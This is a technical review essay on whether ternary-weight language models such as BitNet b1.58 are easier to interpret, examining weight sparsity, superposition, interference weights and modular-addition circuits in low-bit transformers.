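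Sparse weights also guarantee that features interact sparsely, as a member of the weight-sparse team explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. This rules out "interference weights", which exist only because features share directions and make the wiring harder to read without serving any purpose. A ternary matrix in which 58% of the weights are nonzero does not guarantee sparse interactions.

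Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The fastest circuits in a graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip scattered zeros. On an Nvidia H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second and all the others about 60 trillion. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The team thinks better software could make weight-sparse models more efficient, but doesn't expect them ever to match dense ones.

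The researchers also could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as an open problem in November 2026. BitNet b1.58 2B4T has about 1.2 billion non-zero ternary weights.

One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quote. The same method might work on a ternary model, but the readable wiring would be in the sparse model, not the ternary one.

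### Describing weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether the surviving weights in sparse models can be understood individually. They applied the description test explained earlier to a sample of MLP weights. For each weight, they kept the best of up to 100 functions and scored it on the text used to produce the description and on new text.

They compared two sparse models, in which about 99% and 98% of the weights are zero, with two dense ones. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

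| Model | Same text | New text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The robust rate comes from the strictest version of the test, which uses ten fresh samples. It shows a wider gap between the sparse and dense models, because many descriptions of dense weights had passed by luck. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia-70m.

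The two Drori models give the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and a training text. The sparse model of Gao and colleagues was trained on Python code, where simple rules about tokens may be easier to find than in ordinary prose. Even in that model, 85% of the surviving weights failed the strict test, though some of them may respond to meaning, which the test cannot capture.

In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, each with its own description. Some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones, a distinction missing from the label "detects numbers". An equivalent account of one gate row in BitNet b1.58 2B4T would need about 1,480 descriptions. Most of those weights probably have very small individual effects, as in the dense models, where few weights had a large enough effect to describe reliably.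 Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test a ternary model, but on this reasoning its robust rate should be closer to those of the dense models than to those of the sparse ones.

### Models that are both ternary and sparse

*Sparse-BitNet* combines ternary weights with additional zeros. Its main purpose is speed, so it uses patterns that graphics processors can exploit. A 2:4 mask allows at most two non-zero weights in every group of four, and a 6:8 mask allows six in every eight. The researchers trained ternary and 16-bit models from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens, with these perplexities at half a billion parameters:

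| | No mask | 6:8 mask | 2:4 mask | Rise with 2:4 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 25.99 | 26.31 | 27.48 | 5.7% |
| 16-bit | 21.91 | 23.11 | 26.03 | 18.8% |

The researchers conclude that ternary models are naturally more compatible with sparsity, but much of the difference has a simpler explanation. Many of the weights the mask removes from a ternary model are already zero, so the model loses fewer connections. If 42% of the weights are zero and the zeros are scattered at random, a 2:4 mask changes only about 14% of all weights in a ternary model from nonzero to zero, compared with 50% in a 16-bit model. For a 6:8 mask, the figures are about 1% and 25%.

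The raw perplexities are more relevant to interpretability. With half its weights removed, the 16-bit model had a perplexity of 26.03, almost the same as the unmasked ternary model's 25.99. The full-precision model therefore probably had more zeros than the ternary one at equal quality. An analyst who wanted a model with fewer connections would have done at least as well by masking ordinary weights.

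These results are also less favourable to ternary weights than the early BitNet comparisons. At 3 billion parameters and without a mask, the ternary model had a perplexity of 17.70, compared with 16.03 for the 16-bit model. The researchers used the same learning rate for both, which may have put the ternary models at a disadvantage, since the BitNet team had found that low-bit training benefits from a higher rate.

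The team also trained half-billion-parameter models with stronger masks, the strongest allowing only two non-zero weights in every eight. The ternary model with that mask has at least 75% zeros and appears to be the sparsest ternary language model so far. Its quality was noticeably worse, since perplexity had already risen by more than 10% with three non-zero weights in eight. A row of 2,560 weights would still have up to 640 connections. The ternary image classifiers that Jia and Rinard verified had about 90% zeros. Weight-sparse transformers become readable at 99% zeros or more, but no one seems to have trained a ternary language model that sparse. Sparse-BitNet did not look for circuits in its models.

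A sparse ternary model looks feasible to build at a small scale. Training could keep the largest latent weights in each matrix, as Gao and colleagues do, and round them to +1 or -1. The Sparse-BitNet experiments suggest ranking the weights by latent size, letting removed weights keep receiving gradients, and applying the mask from early in training. Comparing the result with a full-precision model that has equally many connections would show whether discrete values add anything once the wiring is sparse. The string-closing circuit might still work after rounding, since it mainly depends on whether a quote is present and which of two types it is. The bracket circuit depends on how strong a signal is relative to a threshold, so it might need several ternary connections to replace one full-precision weight.

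## Superposition when weights take three values

The fourth premise, that three values leave less room for superposition, is the most directly about features. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and toy networks, because no one seems to have compared superposition in ternary and full-precision language models.

### Two opposite expectations

In the comments on the 2022 proposal, Am8ryllis argued that n bits can hold more than n features if few are active at once. The features would have to sit at the corners of a cube, but little room would be lost because most of the space is near the corners. Charlie Steiner replied that coarser weights and activations make it harder to fit in that many features without interference. On this view, the extra precision of ordinary networks is useful because it lets a network add features together sensibly and lets an analyst separate them again.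 Am8ryllis still saw no reason to expect a dramatic loss of room. If coarse values did prevent superposition, Am8ryllis would be glad and would simply add more parameters.

A shortage of directions could make a network easier or harder to interpret. The network might represent fewer features and give each one more space, as the premise predicts. Or it might keep all its features and tolerate more interference, as Steiner expected, which would make them harder to recover. If Am8ryllis was right about how much room there is for directions, neither would happen.

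Another commenter on *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* hoped for very wide, sparse networks in which each weight does less. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) offers some support from toy networks that began with eight neurons. On logical formulas with 60 literals (inputs or their negations), splitting the neurons into more neurons cut the average cosine similarity between them from 0.275 to about 0.14, a benefit that comes from width rather than coarse weights. Splitting them at random worked as well as following the structure of the formula.

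### One neuron with weights of +1 and -1

Superposition doesn't need precise weights. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A single neuron stores two features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, as h = f₁ - f₂, using only the weights 1 and -1. ReLU(h) recovers f₁, and ReLU(-h) recovers f₂. This fails only when both features are 1, because they cancel and h is 0.

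If each feature is independently on 3% of the time, both are on together 0.09% of the time, and the readings explain about 97% of each feature's variance. A linear readout could explain at most half. The weights in this network are all +1 or -1, so ternary rounding would not change them.

Coarse weights rule out some arrangements in low dimensions. In a plane, ternary vectors point in only eight directions, 45 degrees apart, so three features can't sit at 120 degrees to one another. But the number of possible ternary vectors triples with each added dimension, and a residual stream has thousands of dimensions.

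### How much room ternary vectors leave

The cosine of the angle between two feature directions measures how strongly they interfere. Suppose two random ternary vectors each have d entries, where each entry is zero with probability z and otherwise +1 or -1 with equal probability.

1. Each vector has about (1 - z)d non-zero entries, so its length is about √((1 - z)d).
2. Both vectors are non-zero at about (1 - z)²d positions. Each of these adds +1 or -1 to their dot product, which therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of (1 - z)√d.
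3. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, (1 - z)d, gives a cosine with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

The share of zeros doesn't affect the typical cosine similarity between two random ternary vectors. At the zero density of BitNet b1.58 2B4T, two vectors of 2,560 entries have about 1,480 non-zero entries each, and both are non-zero at about 855 positions. Their dot product is typically about 29 in magnitude, which gives a cosine similarity of 29 / 1,480, or about 0.02. Random Gaussian vectors with the same number of entries have the same typical similarity.

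The next step is to count how many such vectors can avoid one another. For vectors made only of +1 and -1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits the chance that a given pair has a cosine of at least ε, in either direction, to 2e^(-dε²/2). A set of N vectors has fewer than N²/2 pairs. If N is no more than e^(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that break the limit is below one, so at least one set of N vectors has no such pair. With 2,560 dimensions, the formula guarantees these numbers:

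| Every cosine below | Sign vectors guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 million |
| 0.20 | 130 billion |

This method gives too low a count when directions may overlap only slightly, since the same space holds 2,560 perpendicular directions. Sign vectors can reach that number, because a Hadamard matrix with 2,560 rows exists, and these consist of +1s and -1s and are all perpendicular to one another. *HADAMRNN* (Foucault, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2025) uses Hadamard matrices to build recurrent networks whose binary or sparse ternary weight matrices are exactly orthogonal.

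Dimitris Achlioptas proved a closely related result in *Database-friendly random projections* (2003). A random matrix with entries of -1, 0 and +1, two thirds of them zero, can compress a set of points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. The guarantee is essentially as good as for a matrix of Gaussian numbers.

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, full-precision directions can't overlap much less than random ternary ones. Shi, Li and colleagues give a lower limit on overlap that holds at any precision. For N directions in d dimensions, the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct directions is at least N(N - d)/d. Random ternary directions exceed this minimum by only 2.6% for 100,000 features in 2,560 dimensions. For 10,000 features, they exceed it by 34%, so choosing directions carefully could reduce overlap more.

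### What rounding costs

Steiner's objection is partly valid for a network that has already learned a precise direction. If the entries of a readout direction follow a Gaussian distribution, rounding them with the BitNet rule gives a ternary direction whose cosine with the original is about 0.89. The signal from the intended feature falls by about 11%, while interference from randomly placed features stays the same. Interference grows with √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d is the number of dimensions, so the network would need about 27% more dimensions to restore the original ratio of signal to interference. A model trained with ternary weights from the start may lose less, because training can adjust its directions with the rounding in place.

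Other choices affect the required width far more. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a single layer of threshold neurons needs to read every pairwise AND (whether two given features are both on) from m features with random Gaussian directions. When active features are very rare, the number ranges from 2k log m to 16k log m. This eightfold difference depends on how well the thresholds are chosen and on whether the average number of errors must approach zero or only the chance of any error.

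Steiner was also concerned about coarse activations. Suppose a network adds 20 random sign vectors of 2,560 entries and then keeps only the sign of each total. This rounding lowers the reading for a feature that is present from about 11 standard deviations above the noise to about 9, so even one-bit activations keep most of the signal. Hyperdimensional computing has long relied on this. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes it as computing with superposed random vectors at a precision of as little as one bit per coordinate. BitNet b1.58 2B4T rounds its activations much less coarsely, to 8 bits.

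Features in the model's residual stream also don't have to lie along ternary vectors. The embeddings are full precision, and although each MLP neuron writes along a ternary column, several neurons can write a feature together. If one neuron writes (1, 0, -1) with strength 3 and another writes (1, 1, 0) with strength 1, the result is (4, 1, -3). Each layer has 6,912 neurons writing to 2,560 channels, so their output columns can't all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

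These calculations assume that features are placed at random, which training does not do. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, a network can arrange them so that their overlaps reinforce the signal. Ternary vectors have ample room for superposition, but we can't predict from these calculations how training will use it.

### The toy model trained with BitLinear

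A LessWrong user has tried the experiment on a very small scale, by repeating parts of a well-known study with BitLinear networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze many features through a few hidden neurons and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix WᵀW shows how strongly each pair of features overlaps. If features are often active together, the network represents the most important ones in their own dimensions and leaves out the rest. As features become rarer, it represents more of them in superposition, at first in antipodal pairs, where two features point in opposite directions, as in the one-neuron example.

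The LessWrong user first trained ordinary and BitLinear networks with 20 features and 5 hidden neurons at several levels of feature sparsity. Both kinds followed the same general course, but superposition began a little later in the BitLinear networks. They differed most clearly when each feature was active about 3% of the time. The ordinary network then had overlaps of many sizes, while the BitLinear one had only antipodal pairs and less superposition overall, although it represented a similar number of features. Its biases also turned negative later, which fits with the later start of superposition because negative biases help such a network discard small amounts of interference.

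The second experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 hidden neurons. It measured dimensions per feature, which is the number of neurons divided by the sum of all squared weights. In both kinds of network, this number tended to settle at 1 (one dimension for each feature) or 1/2 (antipodal pairs sharing a dimension). In one small range of sparsity, the BitLinear networks had consistently fewer dimensions per feature. This suggests more superposition, the opposite of the first result, but the measure assumes that every represented feature has a weight vector of length one, which may not be possible with coarse weights.

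The last experiments used correlated features, with 4 features in 2 neurons and 20 features in 10 neurons. Both kinds of network gave perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together and opposite directions to features that tended not to. In the smaller case, the BitLinear directions looked closer to perpendicular.

A commenter was unsure what to expect because coarse weights have two opposing effects. They carry fewer bits, which should push a network to share them among more features, but they also allow fewer distinct combinations, which should limit sharing. The second effect probably explains the tidier antipodal pairs. Five ternary weights can form only 242 non-zero vectors, but these include the opposite of every vector. Thirty ternary weights can form about 200 trillion, so this restriction should matter much less in wider networks and hardly at all in a language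 model.

The study's author considered the work far too limited for strong conclusions. The write-up describes only one BitLinear network for each sparsity level and doesn't compare the losses of the two kinds of network. Without repeated runs, a difference in one narrow range could be chance. And if the BitLinear networks reconstructed their inputs less accurately, they might show less superposition only because they had learned less.

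### Computing with superposed features

A network must also combine the features it stores. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. Under suitable sparsity, n neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n. But for a broad class of logical tasks, n neurons whose weights each have a fixed number of bits can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

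The number of bits in a network's weights limits how many pairwise ANDs it can compute, because the weights must at least specify which pair of features each output combines. With 100,000 input features there are 5 billion possible pairs, so each output takes about 32 bits. The 69 million ternary weights in one layer of BitNet b1.58 2B4T carry at most 108 million bits, enough for about 3.3 million ANDs. Weights of 16 bits would raise this limit tenfold, if training could make use of every bit. But even the ternary limit is about 480 ANDs for every MLP neuron in the layer, which allows a great deal of superposition.

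Such counts show only what is possible with a given number of bits. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit design whose input weights are all 0 or 1. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. To find whether features a and b are both on, the network averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

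Suppose there are 1,000 features, and at most two are on at once. There are also 10,000 neurons, each connected to a random tenth of the features. About 100 neurons are then connected to both features in any given pair.

- **If a and b are on,** each of these neurons outputs 1 + 1 - 1 = 1, and the average is 1.
- **If a and c are on,** only the neurons that are also connected to c output 1. There are about 10 of them, so the average is about 0.1.
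- **If c and e are on,** a neuron must be connected to all four features to output 1. About one is, so the average is about 0.01.

A threshold of one half separates the correct case from the others, so the 10,000 neurons can compute all 499,500 pairwise ANDs, about 50 per neuron.

This design is also a counterexample to kromem's suggestion that neurons would have cleaner meanings if all their roles worked best with the same ternary weights. Every role of a neuron here needs the same weight, +1, on each of its inputs, but each neuron is still connected to about 100 features and helps detect some 4,950 different pairs of them.

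Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer of random Gaussian weights, with no training and no biases, contains every pairwise AND in a form that a linear readout can recover. Their readout uses only two values, a positive number and its negative. The same idea works if the input weights are random signs. The readout for a AND b then takes the average output of neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign, and subtracts the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs. If both features are on, same-sign neurons output 2 or 0, with an average of 1, while opposite-sign neurons output 0. If only a is on, both groups average one half, so the difference is zero. Other active features add noise and weaken the signal, so more neurons are needed.

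This result complicates the search for features in any model, ternary or not. A probe (a simple readout trained to detect a property) may find an AND that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the feature in its computation.

Adler and Shavit's construction keeps both its inputs and its outputs in superposition. Its matrices are products of simpler ones whose entries are 0, 1 or a single fraction. Each entry in the products is a small whole number times one shared constant, much like a BitNet matrix and its scale. If the whole numbers follow the distribution given in the paper, about 74% are 0 or 1 and most of the rest are 2 or 3, so the matrices aren't strictly ternary. A ternary network could replace a weight of 2 with two copies of the input neuron, but it would need to be wider. The shared constant can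 be approximate because the construction applies a threshold to its results, which removes small errors before the next layer.

Both papers study on-off features, only a few of which are active at once, in networks with plain ReLU neurons instead of BitNet's gated ones. They show that coarse weights can compute in superposition, but not that ternary training would find such solutions. Ordinary training does seem to find something similar. Adler and Shavit cite later work in which small networks trained by gradient descent developed one of the pair's techniques. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studies a trained network that uses overlapping sets of neurons to handle 100 features, each active 2% of the time. An active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, and the network compensates by making every active output slightly too small.

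### Would rounding remove interference weights?

An analyst who has found the right features usually works out how they are connected by calculating a virtual weight for each pair. This weight measures how much one feature directly affects the other through the model's actual weights. Some virtual weights are the interference weights mentioned earlier, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies in small networks.

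Ternary vectors also produce virtual weights that serve no purpose. In a stream with four channels, let feature A be (1, 1, 1, 1) and feature B be (1, 1, 1, -1). A layer that copies the stream should connect each feature only to itself. But when A is active, a readout for B gives (1 + 1 + 1 - 1) / 4 = 0.5. An analyst would see a virtual weight of 0.5 from A to B, even though every entry in both vectors is exactly +1 or -1.

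Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define interference weights. One is to compare the virtual weights with those of an ideal, larger network that doesn't need superposition. The other is to remove a virtual weight and count it as useful if the loss rises. They trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions from two random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights had no consistent relationship between runs. In real models, useful and interference weights overlap in size, so an analyst can't simply ignore the small ones.

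A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, shows this in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

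Helpful and harmful weights appeared at every magnitude. Ranking them by their effect on the model's predictions worked much better than ranking them by magnitude. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the researchers estimate that the model has more helpful virtual weights than parameters, so filtering out interference would still leave a very large number of connections.

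BitNet's rounding rule does not filter out interference weights. It sets a stored weight to zero if its latent weight is small, but interference weights come from sums over many stored weights. Among random ternary vectors with 2,560 entries and BitNet's zero density, only about 1.4% of pairs have a dot product of exactly zero. The minimum on total overlap also applies at any precision. With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the sizes used in the one-layer transformer, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0605 for any equal-length directions and about 0.0625 for random ternary ones. Rounding therefore cannot remove the interference or make it much worse on average.

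Training might still have more trouble removing particular harmful overlaps between features when weights are ternary. In the four-channel example, changing B's third entry to -1 would make it perpendicular to A. But it would also shift B's overlap with every other feature that uses the third channel, by 0.5 if that feature is also made of +1s and -1s. Full-precision training can limit these side effects by changing many weights slightly. A single flip changes overlaps far less in a stream with 2,560 channels, so this disadvantage may be small.

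The one-layer transformer is small enough that researchers could train a ternary version on the same text, find its features with the same method, and compare the share of harmful virtual weights in the two models. They would need to control for width and loss.

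## The algorithm a ternary transformer learns for modular addition

The fifth premise is that discrete weights steer training toward discrete, readable algorithms. The only direct test seems to be the modular-addition comparison introduced earlier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained small transformers with binary and ternary weights and looked for the algorithm already found in a full-precision one. The low-bit networks learned a similar algorithm, but Li found it harder to read.

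### The clock algorithm

Modulo 12, as on a clock face, 7 + 8 is 3. One way to compute this is to give each number an angle, 30 degrees for each step around the clock. The number 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The angles sum to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, and 3 is at 90 degrees.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 uses this method, with sines and cosines in place of angles:

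1. The embedding turns each number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn), a point on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the two points with the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b - c)), which is largest when c is correct.

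For 7 and 8 modulo 12, the second step gives 0.43 - 0.43 = 0 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the coordinates of the point at 90 degrees.

With 113 numbers, one circle barely separates the answers: the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6, because no wrong answer is close to the correct one on every circle.

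Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. But the team did not explain how the MLP's neurons carry out their part of the calculation, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out.

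The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it failed on the other pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This sudden, late generalisation is called grokking. The clock circuit had been forming gradually since about epoch 1,400, and accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised.

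### The pizza algorithm

Similar networks can learn a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the clock algorithm, but one with constant attention learned what they call the pizza algorithm. The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles.

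On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that sums to 3 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has its own line. The network only needs to find the line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint.

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 sum to 8, and 2 and 8 sum to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Using several circles reduces the problem. Zhong and colleagues found that the network was right 32.8% of the time when they kept only one circle and 91.4% of the time when they kept three.

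The clock algorithm has to multiply activations, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. Small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can change which algorithm it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract description that covers the different circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also try to unify the two algorithms in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*.

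### Li's binary and ternary networks

Li copied the dimensions of the network Nanda and colleagues had studied: modulus 113, one layer, a residual stream of 128 channels, 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Li kept the attention and MLP matrices binary or ternary throughout training, using the BitNet rules and the straight-through estimator. The embedding and the output layer stayed in full precision because the network failed to train when Li made them binary too. Li also had to add a normalisation step before the output layer.

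Most of the results are for the binary network. Li describes the ternary network as falling between the binary and full-precision networks. The full-precision figures in the table come from Nanda and colleagues.

| | Full precision | Ternary | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs of training | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Final loss on unseen pairs | 0.00000024 | about 0.03 | about 0.01 |
| Groks with weight decay | Yes | Yes | Yes, in far fewer epochs |
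| Groks without weight decay | No | No | No |
| A few frequencies stand out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise at other frequencies | Least | Intermediate | Most |
| Fit of neurons to a single frequency | Best | Intermediate | Worst |

Li had expected that discrete weights might lead to a simple discrete algorithm, but concluded that these results are evidence against that idea. They are also evidence against using low-bit networks as a more interpretable alternative, since the same techniques gave a less clear picture of the ternary transformer than of the full-precision one.

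There is good evidence that the networks learned some kind of Fourier method, because a few frequencies stand out in both the embeddings and the output scores. It is less certain which method they learned, because the clock and pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles and so both produce such frequencies. Li acknowledges that the study doesn't settle the matter. Zhong and colleagues used a simple check that could help, measuring how little a network's score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, their pizza network got 0.17 and their clock network 0.85.

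The full-precision parts also limit what we can learn from the experiment about discrete weights. By the dimensions above, the embedding and output layer contain about 29,000 numbers and the low-bit matrices about 197,000. The full-precision share is about 13%, close to the 14% in BitNet b1.58 2B4T, so the experiment is a reasonable small-scale model of BitNet. But the sines and cosines are stored in the embedding, which is full-precision. A network with ternary embeddings would have to represent numbers differently and might learn a different algorithm.

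### Why the low-bit networks looked noisier

Rounding alone would produce some noise. If a neuron should respond to one direction in the 128-channel stream, its rounded weights have a cosine of about 0.89 with that direction when they are ternary, as in the earlier calculation, and about 0.80 when they are binary. The rest of the rounded vector points in a roughly random direction and picks up the other four frequencies. If the five circles are the same size, the neuron receives about 1.7% as much power from the other frequencies as from its own with ternary weights, and about 3.6% with binary weights. Li found the same order, and the effect would build up over several matrices. The noise could therefore come from coarse weights in a clock or pizza algorithm rather than from a different algorithm.

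Unfinished training is another possible cause. In the full-precision network, the unwanted frequencies faded mainly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Li stopped training at 10,000 epochs. The binary networks generalised earlier, so they may have finished this stage, but their loss was still tens of thousands of times higher than the full-precision network's. The added normalisation may account for some of this gap. It fixes the size of the output layer's input vector, so very confident predictions require large output weights, which weight decay discourages. Li does not report the loss of a full-precision network with the same normalisation and training time, so the noise comparison does not control for model quality.

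Noise can also come from the method of analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) re-examines networks that learned modular multiplication. Earlier work had found that almost every frequency mattered in these networks, but it had used the Fourier transform that suits addition. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With the numbers ordered by exponent, a few frequencies were enough. Li used the right transform for addition, and the main frequencies showed up, so the method of analysis is unlikely to explain all the noise. But Li's techniques came from a study of full-precision networks, and a method designed for rounded weights might give a clearer picture.

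### Grokking in fewer epochs

Li suggests that binary networks grok sooner because they are less expressive and so have less room to memorise. The theory of the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs the sign of its weighted sum, gives this some support. Suppose a student perceptron learns from examples labelled by a teacher perceptron, and both have weights of +1 or -1. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), once there are more than about 1.245 examples per weight, the only student that fits them all is typically a copy of the teacher. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes this as a jump from poor to perfect generalisation. However, the jump happens as the number of examples grows, while grokking happens as training continues on a fixed set of examples.

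Li's networks had far more capacity than they needed to memorise the training data. If the training set was again 30% of all pairs, storing the answers takes about 26,000 bits, and the binary matrices hold 197,000. Other differences could explain the faster grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that weight decay is the main influence on whether and when networks grok, and that many apparent differences between models come from how researchers optimised and regularised them. Li used the same learning rate and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues, but these settings affect binary weights differently.

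A binary weight is the sign of its latent weight after subtracting the mean of the matrix. Shrinking all the latent weights by the same factor leaves every sign unchanged, so weight decay can't make binary weights smaller the way it does ordinary weights. It could still make the signs easier to flip, or act through the full-precision embedding and output layer. Applying weight decay to only one of these parts at a time would show which effect matters.

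### A simpler algorithm that training did not find

The most obvious discrete method is to add the numbers as ordinary integers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. A ternary network with Li's architecture could do this with two MLP neurons, leaving aside the shared scales and any rounding of activations. The embedding would store each number's value in one channel, and attention would add the two values to give a total s. The neurons would compute

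h₁ = ReLU(s - 112) and h₂ = ReLU(s - 113)

The difference h₁ - h₂ is 0 if s is 112 or less, and 1 otherwise. The full-precision output layer could then calculate r = s - 113(h₁ - h₂) and score each answer c by 2cr - c², which is highest when c equals r. The low-bit weights would all be -1, 0 or +1, and the embedding would supply the constants 112 and 113.

Zero weights make this much easier because they disconnect the two neurons from the other channels. In a binary network, every neuron takes input from every channel, so unwanted inputs would have to cancel. Li's main experiment used a binary network, where such a method is harder to express.

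Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, offer an explanation of why training leads to the Fourier method. It is based on the margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score, for a given overall size of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and squared activations, they proved that every solution with the largest possible margin uses a single frequency in each neuron. Networks trained with a slight penalty on large weights approached such a solution. Other solutions fit all the data without relying on a few frequencies, but they have smaller margins and training does not reach them.

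In the two-neuron method, the correct answer beats its neighbours by only 1, while some output weights are as large as 112², or 12,544. With five circles, the lead is about 2.4 and no sine or cosine exceeds 1. A person would find the two-neuron method much simpler, but a training procedure that penalises large weights favours the circles.

### Would full-precision training find the same algorithms?

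Li doubts that low-bit networks will learn simpler algorithms on other tasks. One reason is that a full-precision network can copy any binary or ternary network by using the same weights, but the reverse is not true. Li therefore thinks low-bit networks are unlikely to learn better algorithms.

The premise is correct, so ternary weights cannot make any new algorithm possible, and a full-precision network can reach a loss at least as low as the best ternary one. But the premise doesn't determine which algorithm training finds, or which is easiest to interpret. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates what quantized networks can approximate from how they train and how well they generalise, and Li's argument concerns only the first.

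A network doesn't necessarily learn a solution that it can represent. In Li's results, the ternary network's loss on unseen pairs was about three times as high as the binary network's, even though a ternary matrix can copy any binary one, up to its scale, by having no zeros. Likewise, the standard transformer that Zhong and colleagues trained learned the clock algorithm, although a standard transformer can represent the pizza algorithm by setting its queries to zero, which makes its attention constant.

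Discrete weights also help training find the right answer in one simple case. In *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space*, Rosen-Zvi and Kanter studied a student perceptron learning from a teacher whose weights were all -1, 0 or +1. The student kept continuous weights, adjusted them after each example, and rounded them to the same three values to make predictions. This resembles BitNet's latent weights, except that the student's updates ignored the rounding.

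They found that a student using its continuous weights kept getting closer to the teacher but never matched it exactly, with an error rate roughly inversely proportional to α, the number of examples per weight. The rounded student's error fell much faster, roughly as e^(-Kα²) for a constant K, and with a finite number of weights it eventually matched the teacher exactly. Each continuous weight only had to be on the correct side of its thresholds, because rounding then removed the remaining error.

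The continuous student could also have represented the teacher, so the two students' results did not differ because of what each could represent. But the teacher was itself ternary, so the example is weak evidence about tasks with no underlying ternary rule. Full-precision training can also produce nearly discrete weights on its own. Morwani and colleagues proved that in sparse parity, which asks whether an odd number of a few chosen bits are on, the solution with the largest margin gives all the relevant bits weights of the same size.

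### Does gradient descent rule out discrete algorithms?

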